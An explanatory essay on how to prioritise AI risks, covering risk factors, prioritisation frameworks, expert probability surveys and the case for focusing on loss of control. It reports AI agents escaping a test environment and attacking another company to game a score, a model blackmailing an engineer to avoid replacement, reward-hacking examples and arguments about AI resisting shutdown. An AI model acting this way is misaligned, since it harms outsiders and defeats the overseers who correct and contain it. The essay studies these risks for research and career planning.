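# Choosing which AI issues to prioritise: direct risks, risk factors and meta-level work

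## What counts as a direct risk, a risk factor and meta-level work

People who want advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to go well have to decide which of its problems to work on. Some study how to keep AI systems under human control. Some try to calm the race between the companies that build those systems. Others recruit researchers, or compare problems to find out which matter most. Three categories help to keep these efforts apart:

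- A direct risk is a way in which advanced AI, or its use, could itself bring about a catastrophe or a lasting great harm. For example, a terrorist group might use an AI system to design a pandemic virus.
- A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of a catastrophe without having to cause it by itself. Two companies racing to release the stronger model each have a reason to cut their safety tests short. The race harms nobody directly, but it makes a disaster with one of the models more likely.
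- Meta-level work improves how people tackle direct risks and risk factors. A course that retrains software engineers as safety researchers is meta-level work, and it reduces risk only through what its graduates go on to do.

Direct risks and risk factors are features of the world, while meta-level work is something people do about them. This difference makes it hard to put all three on one list.

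The worst outcome considered here is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the topic to academic research in 2002. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An Effective Altruism Forum post, *What is existential security*, lists three forms such a catastrophe could take: extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopia.

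The definition can apply even if nobody dies. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives two examples: humanity could lose control over its future to highly intelligent AI systems, or a dangerous group could use AI to gain and keep unprecedented power over everyone else. A pandemic that killed a billion people would fall outside the definition if civilisation later recovered. Direct risk is a wider category, and would include that pandemic if AI had helped to cause it.

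### Where the idea of a risk factor comes from

Ord borrowed the idea of a risk factor from global health. Researchers in that field divide ill health by cause, such as cancer or heart attacks. They also ask how much ill health, across all causes, would disappear if nobody smoked. Writers on existential risk had mostly kept to the first approach, treating asteroids, pandemics, AI and other threats separately. Ord added the second, and proposed measuring a risk factor by how much total existential risk would fall without it. He called the opposite, a condition that lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe, a security factor. One example would be a working channel through which rival governments could warn each other about a dangerous AI system.

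Ord's main example of a risk factor was war between the world's most powerful countries or blocs. He wrote that such a war seemed unlikely for the foreseeable future, but that a century is a long time. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) explains how the war could add to existential risk even if humanity survived it. It might push the countries involved to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to fund the development of worse ones.

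Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen then apply the concept to AI in a position paper. They hypothesise that governments that come to believe they are in an AI arms race may cooperate less, take fewer safety precautions and invest in autonomous weapons. None of this requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can compete with humans at almost all intellectual work. The paper does not try to weigh the harm against the ways AI might reduce existential risk.

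Tobias Baumann had used the term a year before Ord's book, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019). S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Baumann named four factors that would make them worse:

- advanced technological capabilities;
- a lack of effort to prevent s-risks, which may come from competitive pressure, ignorance or indifference;
- weak security and law enforcement;
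- polarised values.

Baumann's definition differs from Ord's only in that it also counts factors that raise the magnitude of a harm, not just its probability. This addition makes sense for suffering, which comes in degrees, but would make little sense for extinction.

Baumann also guessed that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. For example, people with bitterly opposed values may still avoid the worst outcomes if somebody enforces a few basic rules, such as a ban on deliberate harm. He gave no data for this, but the reasoning has a close parallel in work on human extinction.

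Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of defence. People can prevent a catastrophe, respond to it before it becomes global, or be resilient enough to survive and rebuild afterwards. A hazard has to get through all three to cause extinction, so its probability of doing so is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the hazard gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction. In this scheme, a risk factor is anything that weakens the layers against many hazards at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the examples of bad global governance and regional wars, which can hinder international cooperation even if they never spread.

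As an invented example, suppose a virus designed with AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the catastrophe has a 20% chance of becoming global, and a global catastrophe has a 5% chance of ending in extinction. The overall chance of extinction is 0.1%. Now suppose a regional war stops health agencies from working together and raises each of the three chances by half, to 15%, 30% and 7.5%. The chance of extinction rises to about 0.34%, more than three times as high, although the war released no virus. If the war had weakened only one layer, the risk would have risen by half. A risk factor's effect therefore depends heavily on how many layers it reaches, which is usually a matter of judgement.

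Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway, as a smaller, real example. The airport was congested with extra planes because of a terrorist attack at another airport, so planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Without the attack, this standard precaution would still have been in place, though the attack did not cause the collision in the ordinary sense.

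### Sorting the main AI issues

Most AI issues fit mainly under one of the three headings, and several fit under two. In the table, a direct risk is also classed as a risk factor only if it raises other risks before any catastrophe has happened. Without this rule, almost every direct risk would also be a risk factor, because almost any large disaster weakens the world's defences against the next one.

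| Issue | What it means | Main heading | Second heading, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and gain power that humans cannot take back | Direct risk | None |
| Catastrophic misuse | People use AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks | Direct risk | None |
| Power concentration | A small group uses AI to gain and keep extreme power over everyone else | Direct risk | Risk factor: the group can weaken the courts, elections and press that check other harms |
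| Gradual disempowerment | Humans lose influence step by step because competition rewards handing decisions to AI | Direct risk | Risk factor: each step leaves people less able to notice and correct other failures |
| Treatment of digital minds | People mistreat AI systems that may have feelings or interests of their own | Direct risk | None |
| Races between developers | Companies or states hurry to build stronger AI before their rivals do | Risk factor | None |
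| Great-power conflict | The most powerful countries fight, or prepare to fight, one another | Risk factor | Direct risk: a nuclear war could be a catastrophe in itself, with or without AI |
| Damaged public reasoning | Disinformation and polarisation make it harder for people to agree on facts and act on them | Risk factor | None |
| Better institutional decision-making | Governments and other bodies learn to judge evidence and act on it more reliably | Meta-level work | Security factor: well-run institutions prevent and contain many kinds of disaster |
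| Prioritisation research | Researchers compare problems to find where effort does most good | Meta-level work | None |
| Field-building | Organisations recruit, train and connect people who will work on AI risks | Meta-level work | None |

Power concentration is the clearest example of an issue that is both a direct risk and a risk factor. A permanent dictatorship would be a terrible outcome even if every AI system in it worked exactly as its owners wished. Long before that point, a group that had captured the state could also ignore warnings about unsafe systems or silence the people who gave them, making loss of control more likely. People may work on power concentration to reduce either risk or both, but an estimate of its importance that leaves one out will be too low. An analyst can just as easily make the total too high by counting the avoided loss of control twice, once under power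 concentration and again under loss of control.

Gradual disempowerment is also both a direct risk and a risk factor, but it develops over a longer time. The direct harm is the end state, in which humans no longer influence the decisions that shape their lives. The steps towards it may look like ordinary business choices, but each one gives up a little more of the oversight that people would need to catch other problems.

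Meta-level work and security factors can be hard to separate, as in the case of institutional decision-making. A training programme for civil servants who assess AI safety research looks like meta-level work, but if it succeeds, it makes the government more competent, which is a security factor by Ord's definition. The classification depends on whether one considers the activity or the condition it produces.

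Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe another scheme, which Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe helped to develop. It divides risks into accidents, in which a fault or oversight leads a system to do unexpected harm; deliberate misuse; and structural risks, which arise when AI changes the surrounding environment in disruptive ways. Accidents and misuse roughly correspond to direct risks. Structural risks partly overlap with risk factors. A race between developers is both, whereas gradual disempowerment is a structural risk that would be a direct harm if it ran its course.

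An older division separates near-term from long-term AI issues. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, following the researcher Seth Baum, define near-term AI as AI that already exists or is clearly on its way to deployment, and long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Their definitions depend on the state of the technology, but other writers have used the same terms to describe how soon a harm arrives, how certain it is or how extreme it is. The three categories here sort issues by how they help cause or prevent harm, so a recommendation algorithm in use today can be a risk factor for a catastrophe decades away.

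### Why the worst problem may not be the best one to work on

An issue's category does not settle how much priority it deserves. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the three standard criteria: scale, neglectedness and solvability. Scale is how many people the problem affects, how severely and for how long. Neglectedness is how little others are already doing about it. Solvability is how much difference extra effort would make. The charity calls a problem pressing if an extra year of work on it would have a large effect, so the worst problems are not always the most pressing.

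Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, created the framework, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out a version in numbers. The three parts multiply to give the good that one more person does:

good done per extra person = (good done by solving the whole problem) × (share of the problem that doubled effort would solve) × (proportional increase in effort from one more person)

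In this invented example, solving problem A would be worth 1,000 units of good, and 1,000 people work on it. Solving problem B would be worth 100 units, and 20 people work on it. Doubling the effort on either problem would solve a tenth of it. One more person adds 0.1% to the effort on A, which solves about 0.01% of the problem, worth 0.1 units. One more person adds 5% to the effort on B, which solves about 0.5% of the problem, worth 0.5 units. A newcomer therefore does five times as much good by working on B, even though A is ten times as bad.

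This result depends on diminishing returns. The first people to work on a problem can choose the most promising projects, which leaves less promising ones for those who come later. As a rough rule, 80,000 Hours says that if two problems are equal in scale and one gets ten times the resources, progress on that one is about ten times harder. Differences in resources can be very large. The charity compares about $300 billion a year for global health with less than $100 million for the fight against factory farming. It accepts that returns can instead increase inside a single organisation, or while fewer than about a hundred people work on an issue, which may be true of some AI issues.

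The value of one extra person working on a risk is also a poor guide to how much humanity as a whole should spend on it. Another forum post, *In some cases if a problem is harder humanity should invest*, describes two people with different views of the same risk. Person A thinks each additional worker is ten times as useful as person B does, but B thinks humanity should invest about 10,000 times as much. This is because A expects the value of extra workers to run out soon, while B expects a long and difficult job. So even if governments should spend billions on a risk, it doesn't follow that the next volunteer should work on it.

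Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make a similar point by treating extinction risk as the product of three probabilities. Halving any one of them halves the risk, so effort should go to whichever is easiest to halve. For example, if a large asteroid caused a catastrophe, it would almost certainly become global, so money spent on containing the damage at that stage would achieve little. The money would be better spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies for the survivors. They call it an open and important question whether additional effort is best directed at specific risks, clusters of risks or underlying risk factors.

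Each part of the test is harder to apply to risk factors and meta-level work than to direct risks. A race between developers, for example, matters almost entirely because it makes loss of control or misuse more likely. 80,000 Hours suggests counting such spillovers as part of a problem's scale, along with indirect benefits such as learning which issues matter or building a movement. This works in principle, but it requires estimating how strongly the race affects each of the other risks.

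Neglectedness is also hard to judge when people work on a problem for other reasons. Many diplomats and soldiers already work to prevent great-power war, but few do so because of AI. The charity usually counts only people who deliberately work on the problem, and lowers the solvability score if much of the useful effort is a by-product of something else. A crowded problem can also contain approaches that few people have tried, as the title of the post *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* indicates.

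A problem's score also depends heavily on how broadly an analyst defines it. A carefully chosen narrow problem tends to score better than a broad one. 80,000 Hours gives the example of malaria, which looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an unusually promising part of it. "AI-designed pandemics" can score better than "AI misuse" for the same reason. Before comparing two scores, it helps to check that the problems are similarly broad, and that each problem's scale and neglectedness were assessed using the same definition.

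### Why 80,000 Hours stopped ranking meta problems

Until 2025, 80,000 Hours' list of pressing problems included meta-level work. It had entries on global priorities research, improving institutional decision-making and building effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. 80,000 Hours announced their removal in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (26 June 2025).

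80,000 Hours gave clarity and simplicity as its main reasons. Grouping these entries with the problems they were meant to help solve sometimes confused readers. The charity had always found it hard to rank the two against each other. The entries also repeated material from elsewhere on its site.

Meta-level work is hard to rank because of the formula for an extra person's impact. Scale measures how much good would come from solving the whole problem, and it is unclear what it would mean to solve field-building. A recruiter's value depends on what the recruits go on to do. If they work on catastrophic misuse, the recruiter's score depends on the score for catastrophic misuse, along with guesses about how many recruits stay and whether they would have joined anyway. Scoring recruitment would therefore require scores for the other issues on the list.

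Risk factors present some of the same difficulty, since their importance also comes largely from other problems. The charity still kept great-power conflict on its list, and in the same revision made nuclear weapons part of that entry. War between great powers is a problem that could, in principle, go away, and it would do immense harm even if it led to nothing worse. The charity seems to have separated problems from ways of working on them, and under that distinction a risk factor counts as a problem.

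The revision also added an entry on AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list, and gave more prominence to gradual disempowerment and the moral status of digital minds as emerging priorities. 80,000 Hours had decided in April 2025 to concentrate on helping people navigate the arrival of AGI. It says it is "pretty sure" that the list's order is wrong in at least some ways.

80,000 Hours removed meta-level work from its ranked list without judging it less important. It still calls such work very valuable and describes its own strategy of helping other people find useful careers as meta. Its guidance on community building, priorities research and institutional reform is now among its career reviews, so readers who consult only the ranked list won't see how the charity thinks those options compare with the listed problems.

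## The case for putting loss of control and catastrophic misuse first

Many people who work on AI risk put two direct risks, loss of control and catastrophic misuse, ahead of all other AI issues. They argue that these outcomes may be irreversible and could come soon, that loss of control would make most other questions about AI moot, and that there are concrete projects that could help. These reasons are stronger for loss of control than for misuse, and their strength depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

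### The argument in four steps

Most policy mistakes leave time to learn. A government can repeal a bad law, and regulators can tighten aviation rules after a crash. If AI systems took control of the world, humans might be unable to correct the mistake, because the systems could stop them. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* illustrates the stakes by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. For people alive today, the second is only about 1% worse. But it also prevents all future generations from existing, so anyone who gives weight to their lives would consider it far worse.

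This step of the argument applies less well to misuse. The charity thinks an engineered pandemic could kill over 90% of the population, but the survivors might still rebuild. People who care mainly about the long-term future therefore have more reason to focus on loss of control, while those who care mainly about people alive today may see little difference between the two risks.

The second step is that powerful AI may arrive soon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. Progress could then speed up further through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs when AI does most of the research that improves AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting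 group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The safety researcher Paul Christiano said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

80,000 Hours accepts that an intelligence explosion might never happen, or that shortages of computing power, energy or data could slow it. It still thinks that even a 10% chance of very rapid change would justify preparing now.

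The third step singles out loss of control because, if AI systems took over, human decisions about who should hold power or how to share new wealth would no longer have any effect. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who has written widely on AI, makes this point in Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*. He puts misaligned AI, meaning AI with dangerous aims of its own, at the top of his list of issues and writes that the others "seem irrelevant if this happens". Solving one of those other issues, for example by preventing a dictatorship, would not by itself make AI systems controllable.

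At least one issue, AI welfare, is an exception. If AI systems can have good or bad lives, their welfare would still matter after humans had lost control. The step also applies only weakly to misuse, because survivors of a pandemic would still have to decide how to govern AI.

The last step in the argument is that people can start work on these risks today. Shah and colleagues describe two lines of defence against loss of control. Developers can try to train a system with the right aims, partly by using AI to help humans check answers they can't judge alone. In case that fails, they can treat the system like an untrusted employee, limiting its access and monitoring what it does. Against misuse, developers can test whether a model has dangerous abilities, protect it from theft, and restrict its riskiest functions to vetted users.

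Some defences work outside AI companies. 80,000 Hours suggests sequencing the genetic material in waste water to spot new diseases early, stockpiling protective equipment, and fitting buildings with ultraviolet lights that sterilise the air. These would help against an engineered pandemic whether or not AI had a part in it.

The charity doesn't expect any single AI safety project to solve the problem, but hopes that many small improvements will add up. It admits that progress on AI risk is much harder to measure than progress in global health. Researchers can run useful experiments, but nobody knows how much risk each one removes.

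### Why Karnofsky still puts misalignment first

Karnofsky's overview is useful because he takes the alternatives seriously. Besides misaligned AI, he lists five issues that could shape the long-term future:

- Power imbalances: a country that develops powerful AI a few months before its rivals could end up with technology that is effectively centuries ahead.
- Early applications: the first advanced systems might mainly help people learn, or mainly manipulate them.
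- New life forms: societies may have to decide, for example, whether an AI system that can copy itself billions of times should get a vote for each copy.
- Persistent policies and norms: a society that protects animals well today might keep doing so through rapid technological change.
- Speed of development: people may simply adapt badly to very fast change, which would be a reason to slow it down.

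He wishes more people would think about these issues, but doubts that anyone can yet name goals in most of these areas that will still look right in a radically different world. He is most confident in two broad ideas: it would be bad if AI systems defeated humanity, and good if good decision-makers made the key decisions.

The idea about good decision-makers is hard to act on because each company can claim that it must build powerful AI before a less responsible rival does, and outsiders have few ways to test the claim. Karnofsky also worries that urging the United States to win an AI race would make it less cautious and prompt other governments to start their own projects. Working to prevent an AI takeover doesn't require deciding whom to trust.

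His other reasons for this choice are that misalignment seems likely by default and hard to prevent, that there is still real hope of preventing it, and that wider understanding of the danger should improve the odds. He also thought people gave the threat too little weight compared with the simpler idea of helping the right side win.

That last reason has weakened. In September 2026, the possibility that AI could kill everyone was headline news, although publicity does not mean enough people are working on the problem. Karnofsky calls his ranking "far from absolute" and remains open to projects on all the other issues.

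### The stronger view of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic than Karnofsky, who sees a serious risk but real hopes of avoiding it. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they expect superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Soares as saying he thinks human extinction "is the most likely outcome".

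This view makes the argument about mootness much stronger but weakens the argument from concrete projects. If current methods cannot produce a controllable superhuman system, better monitoring or training may achieve little. 80,000 Hours summarises the pair's position as a call to stop building generally capable AI. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), stopping would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

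Two people can therefore agree that loss of control comes first and still recommend different jobs. Someone who thinks the technical problem is solvable may advise a newcomer to join a research laboratory, while someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares may advise the same person to work on ending the race between developers, which is a risk factor.

80,000 Hours takes a middle position, which it says most people in AI safety share. It thinks a solution is possible with a lot of research and care. One hope is that developers can make today's systems trustworthy enough to help supervise the next generation, and then repeat the process. The charity calls this "a scary plan" but thinks it is the best available if AI development continues. It also thinks research would be useful even if the problem proved unsolvable, because finding this out early would strengthen the case for a pause.

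### Why Google DeepMind concentrates on two of four risk areas

Shah and colleagues sort severe harms by what drives them, because different causes need different defences.

| Risk area | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells an AI system to cause harm, against its developer's wishes | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | An AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | A system gives a convincing answer despite having information that it is wrong |
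| Mistakes | An AI system causes harm without information that it will do so | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs repair |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Developers cut safety work to keep up with one another |

Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They set mistakes aside because, they argue, ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They expect the same methods to work on AI.

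Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks for a different reason. They call these a much bigger category, in which each risk often needs its own solution. Many of the solutions require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer cannot easily create. The choice partly reflects what a company like Google DeepMind can do, so a lawyer or diplomat should not read it as a finding that structural risks matter less. Shah and colleagues describe technical solutions as only half of what is needed, with effective governance as the other half.

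The paper gives a reason to group misuse with misalignment. Both involve an adversary, either a human user or the AI system itself, and some defences work against both. Monitoring can catch a terrorist's request or an AI system's attempt to copy itself out of a laboratory. The two risks can also combine, since a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it escape.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

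The largest body of evidence on how likely an AI catastrophe is comes from surveys of AI researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the question's wording and the results.

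AI Impacts, which conducted that survey, ran another in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The table also includes a 2022 forecasting tournament, described by 80,000 Hours, that compared AI experts with superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events.

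| Respondents | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321 answers) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (1,489 answers) | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

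The median doubled between the two researcher surveys, but this may partly reflect who replied. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for the newer survey responded. People who worry about AI might be keener to reply, or busy developers might be less likely to. The tournament figures are not directly comparable with the survey figures because they leave out futures in which humans survive without power.

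A median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Answers also varied with the wording of the question. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports that in the 2023 survey, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment more than a 10% chance. When asked how good or bad human-level AI would be, 38% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance.

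In a survey reported in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This is evidence of concern, but it can't be used as an estimate of existential risk, because people can want a slower pace for many reasons, including lost jobs.

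Individual warnings are weaker evidence than surveys. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss in an interview for the non-profit Palisade Research. Both men know the technology well, but people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to choose safety work and to speak publicly about it. Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees are not a representative sample.

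*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) argues that data do not support specialists' percentage estimates of catastrophic risk from AI. This is a fair warning against treating the estimates like an engine's failure rate, since there are no past AI takeovers to count. They are still useful as summaries of informed judgement, and they show that many specialists take the risk seriously. But they are too uncertain to show that one catastrophe is, say, twice as likely as another.

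### Agents that broke out of a test in 2026

Until recently, the evidence that AI systems might act against their developers' wishes came mainly from theory and artificial tests. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (systems that can carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and then attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI invited two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate.

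According to SMARTmania's account of their main findings, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could game it. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the breach while it was happening, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

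This is direct evidence that agents can cross a boundary their developers set, cause real harm to outsiders, and coordinate in large numbers before anyone steps in. It also suggests that a company will not always notice a failure in its own laboratory straight away.

The incident is much weaker evidence of an existential threat. The agents were trying to get a better test score, and the findings contain no evidence that they sought lasting power over people. The test was also about hacking, so it is a less reliable guide to how agents would behave in ordinary work. A takeover would require systems that could keep their power after humans had noticed and tried to stop them. Someone who already thought a takeover possible has reason to consider it more likely, especially if they had expected developers to keep agents contained, but the incident is not enough to determine how much more likely.

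### Would AI systems seek that much power?

David Thorstad, a philosopher, challenges the argument at an earlier point. Many people expect capable AI to seek power because of instrumental convergence: the idea that very different aims give an agent reason to pursue the same things, such as money, computing power and protection from being switched off. In Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he separates three claims that are easy to run together:

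1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
3. They would probably pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for an existential catastrophe needs claim 3, but its defenders mostly argue for claim 1. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI system could likewise find power useful without being willing to disempower humanity to get it.

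Defenders reply that AI systems may lack such restraints because training is imperfect. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts that such failures happen, but says that none comes close to catastrophic scale and that many involve very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

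He also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They define the power of a situation s as the average value an agent could obtain from it in future, across the different goals it might have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total reward from acting as well as possible from s onwards. R(s), the reward for being in s now, is subtracted because power concerns only the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Turner and colleagues prove that situations with more options have at least as much power under most ways of rearranging the rewards. An agent that has been switched off can only stay off, so avoiding shutdown is the better choice under most rearrangements.

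Thorstad replies that counting goals does not predict behaviour. Suppose designers add a large set of harmless states that an agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. By the same theorem, most goals would favour entering one of those states and counting sheep forever. Either that prediction is right and designers have an easy way to make AI safe, or it is wrong and counting options is also a poor reason to expect agents to resist being switched off. Training does not pick goals at random, so it can be likely to produce a safe goal even if very few possible goals are safe.

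Experiments provide the best reply to Thorstad. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to emails indicating that a new model would soon replace it, and others suggesting that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model blackmailed the engineer in 90% of cases, even after noting in its written reasoning that this was "risky and unethical". That a model can explain why something is wrong, as GPT-4o did, is therefore weak evidence that it won't do it.

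This doesn't close the gap Thorstad identified. The situation was artificial, and researchers still debate why the model acted as it did. The blackmail and the attack on Hugging Face support the claim that AI systems will sometimes break rules to achieve a goal, but both fall far short of an attempt to disempower humanity.

Thorstad's paper shows that the leading arguments fail to establish that AI systems would seek catastrophic power, but it does not show that a takeover is unlikely. Someone choosing what to work on can act on a modest probability without proof. The paper's objections also mostly don't apply to misuse, where a person supplies the harmful aim.

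Catastrophic misuse may be difficult to carry out. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that an AI-designed virus would probably fail, because making one requires many steps to go right in the correct order. In the same article, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project says he can easily imagine a much smarter AI system tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus, but he is describing a system that pursues its own aims, not human misuse. The difficulty Xing describes is a reason to expect fewer successful attacks by people, though a skilled group with a laboratory might still overcome it.

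### How the case depends on the probability of takeover

A simple model shows how much work the probability does. Let p be the chance that AI systems take over, and assume that the future is worth nothing if they do. One more person could reduce p by a proportion r, or could work on another issue and make futures without a takeover better by a proportion s. Measured as a share of the value of a future without a takeover:

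gain from preventing takeover = p × r

gain from working on the other issue = (1 − p) × s

Preventing takeover is the better choice when r is more than (1 − p) / p times s. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, although 5% and 10% match the medians in the researcher surveys.

| Chance of takeover | Value that other work keeps | How many times larger r must be than s |
|---|---|---|
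| 1% | 99% | 99 |
| 5% | 95% | 19 |
| 10% | 90% | 9 |
| 25% | 75% | 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | About 0.1 |

If the chance of takeover is 10%, the argument that takeover makes everything else moot reduces the value of other work by only a tenth. Loss of control can still come first, but only if one person can reduce the risk of takeover by a proportion more than nine times as large as the improvement they could make elsewhere. Karnofsky's doubts about the other issues are, in effect, a reason to think this improvement would be small. If the chance of takeover is 1%, the required advantage is so large that only a very unusual opportunity would justify putting loss of control first.

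If the probability of AI takeover is 90%, almost any realistic chance of preventing it would be worth taking. The philosopher William MacAskill, who argues for a wider agenda, accepts that a very high probability of takeover would undercut his view. Even then, technical research might have only a tiny chance of preventing takeover if the problem is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, which is why their position leads towards stopping development instead.

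The best choice also depends on the person, because r and s vary with skills and opportunities as well as with the problem. 80,000 Hours ranks loss of control first, but describes it as nearly tied with AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics. It advises people to take an excellent opportunity on a lower-ranked problem over a mediocre one on a higher-ranked problem, and thinks the right person could do even more good by pioneering an emerging issue.

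Supporters of this priority can reply that work on loss of control needs a wider range of people than it first appears. 80,000 Hours says the field needs policy specialists, communicators and managers as well as engineers. It gives the example of Neel Nanda, who as a mathematics student expected to go into finance or take a master's degree. He was sceptical about making the long-term future a moral priority, but decided that AI posed a real risk to people alive today. He now leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how AI models work internally. His example shows that people can move into the field from elsewhere, but a biologist with a good plan for detecting new pandemics may still do more good by staying in biology.

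## The case for a wider set of direct harms

If developers solved the problem of loss of control, AI systems would do what their operators wanted, so it would still matter who the operators were and what they wanted. A general could order an army of machines to seize the government. A company could legally own millions of digital workers that feel pain. MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, argue that harms like these could last as long as the effects of extinction, and that too few people work on them.

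MacAskill surveys possible remedies in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He expects many of the ideas to prove misguided or even harmful on closer study, so the proposals below are untested starting points for research.

### Power concentration

Anyone who seizes power today needs help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and enough of them may refuse. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing their jobs. Forethought summarises work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on AI-enabled coups, which describes three dangerous developments:

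- Developers could make AI systems loyal to an individual leader instead of an institution.
- Someone could hide a secret loyalty in systems that everyone else believes are neutral.
- A small group could gain sole access to AI that excels at strategy, hacking or weapons development.

A dictatorship can fall when soldiers or workers withdraw their support. One that relied on AI would not need soldiers or workers, and could set AI systems to enforce its laws indefinitely.

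One proposal is to require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Developers would test for hidden loyalties, and tight security would stop even senior executives from secretly changing a system. Armed forces could also buy AI from several suppliers, so that one compromised company would not control every weapon. Other measures are riskier. Helping democracies build AI faster might stop autocracies from dominating the world, but Forethought accepts that steps like this could contribute to an arms race.

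MacAskill gives three reasons to think a coup would be worse than the alternative: seizing power favours ruthless people, dictators don't have to defend their views in public, and a world with one ruler loses the gains from trade between people with different values. An online critic replied that an AI-enabled takeover might reward technical foresight more than ruthlessness, and that persuasive AI could ruin public debate even in a democracy. These are fair doubts about the average dictator, but in a dictatorship everything would still depend on one person's judgement, with nobody able to correct it.

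### Gradual disempowerment

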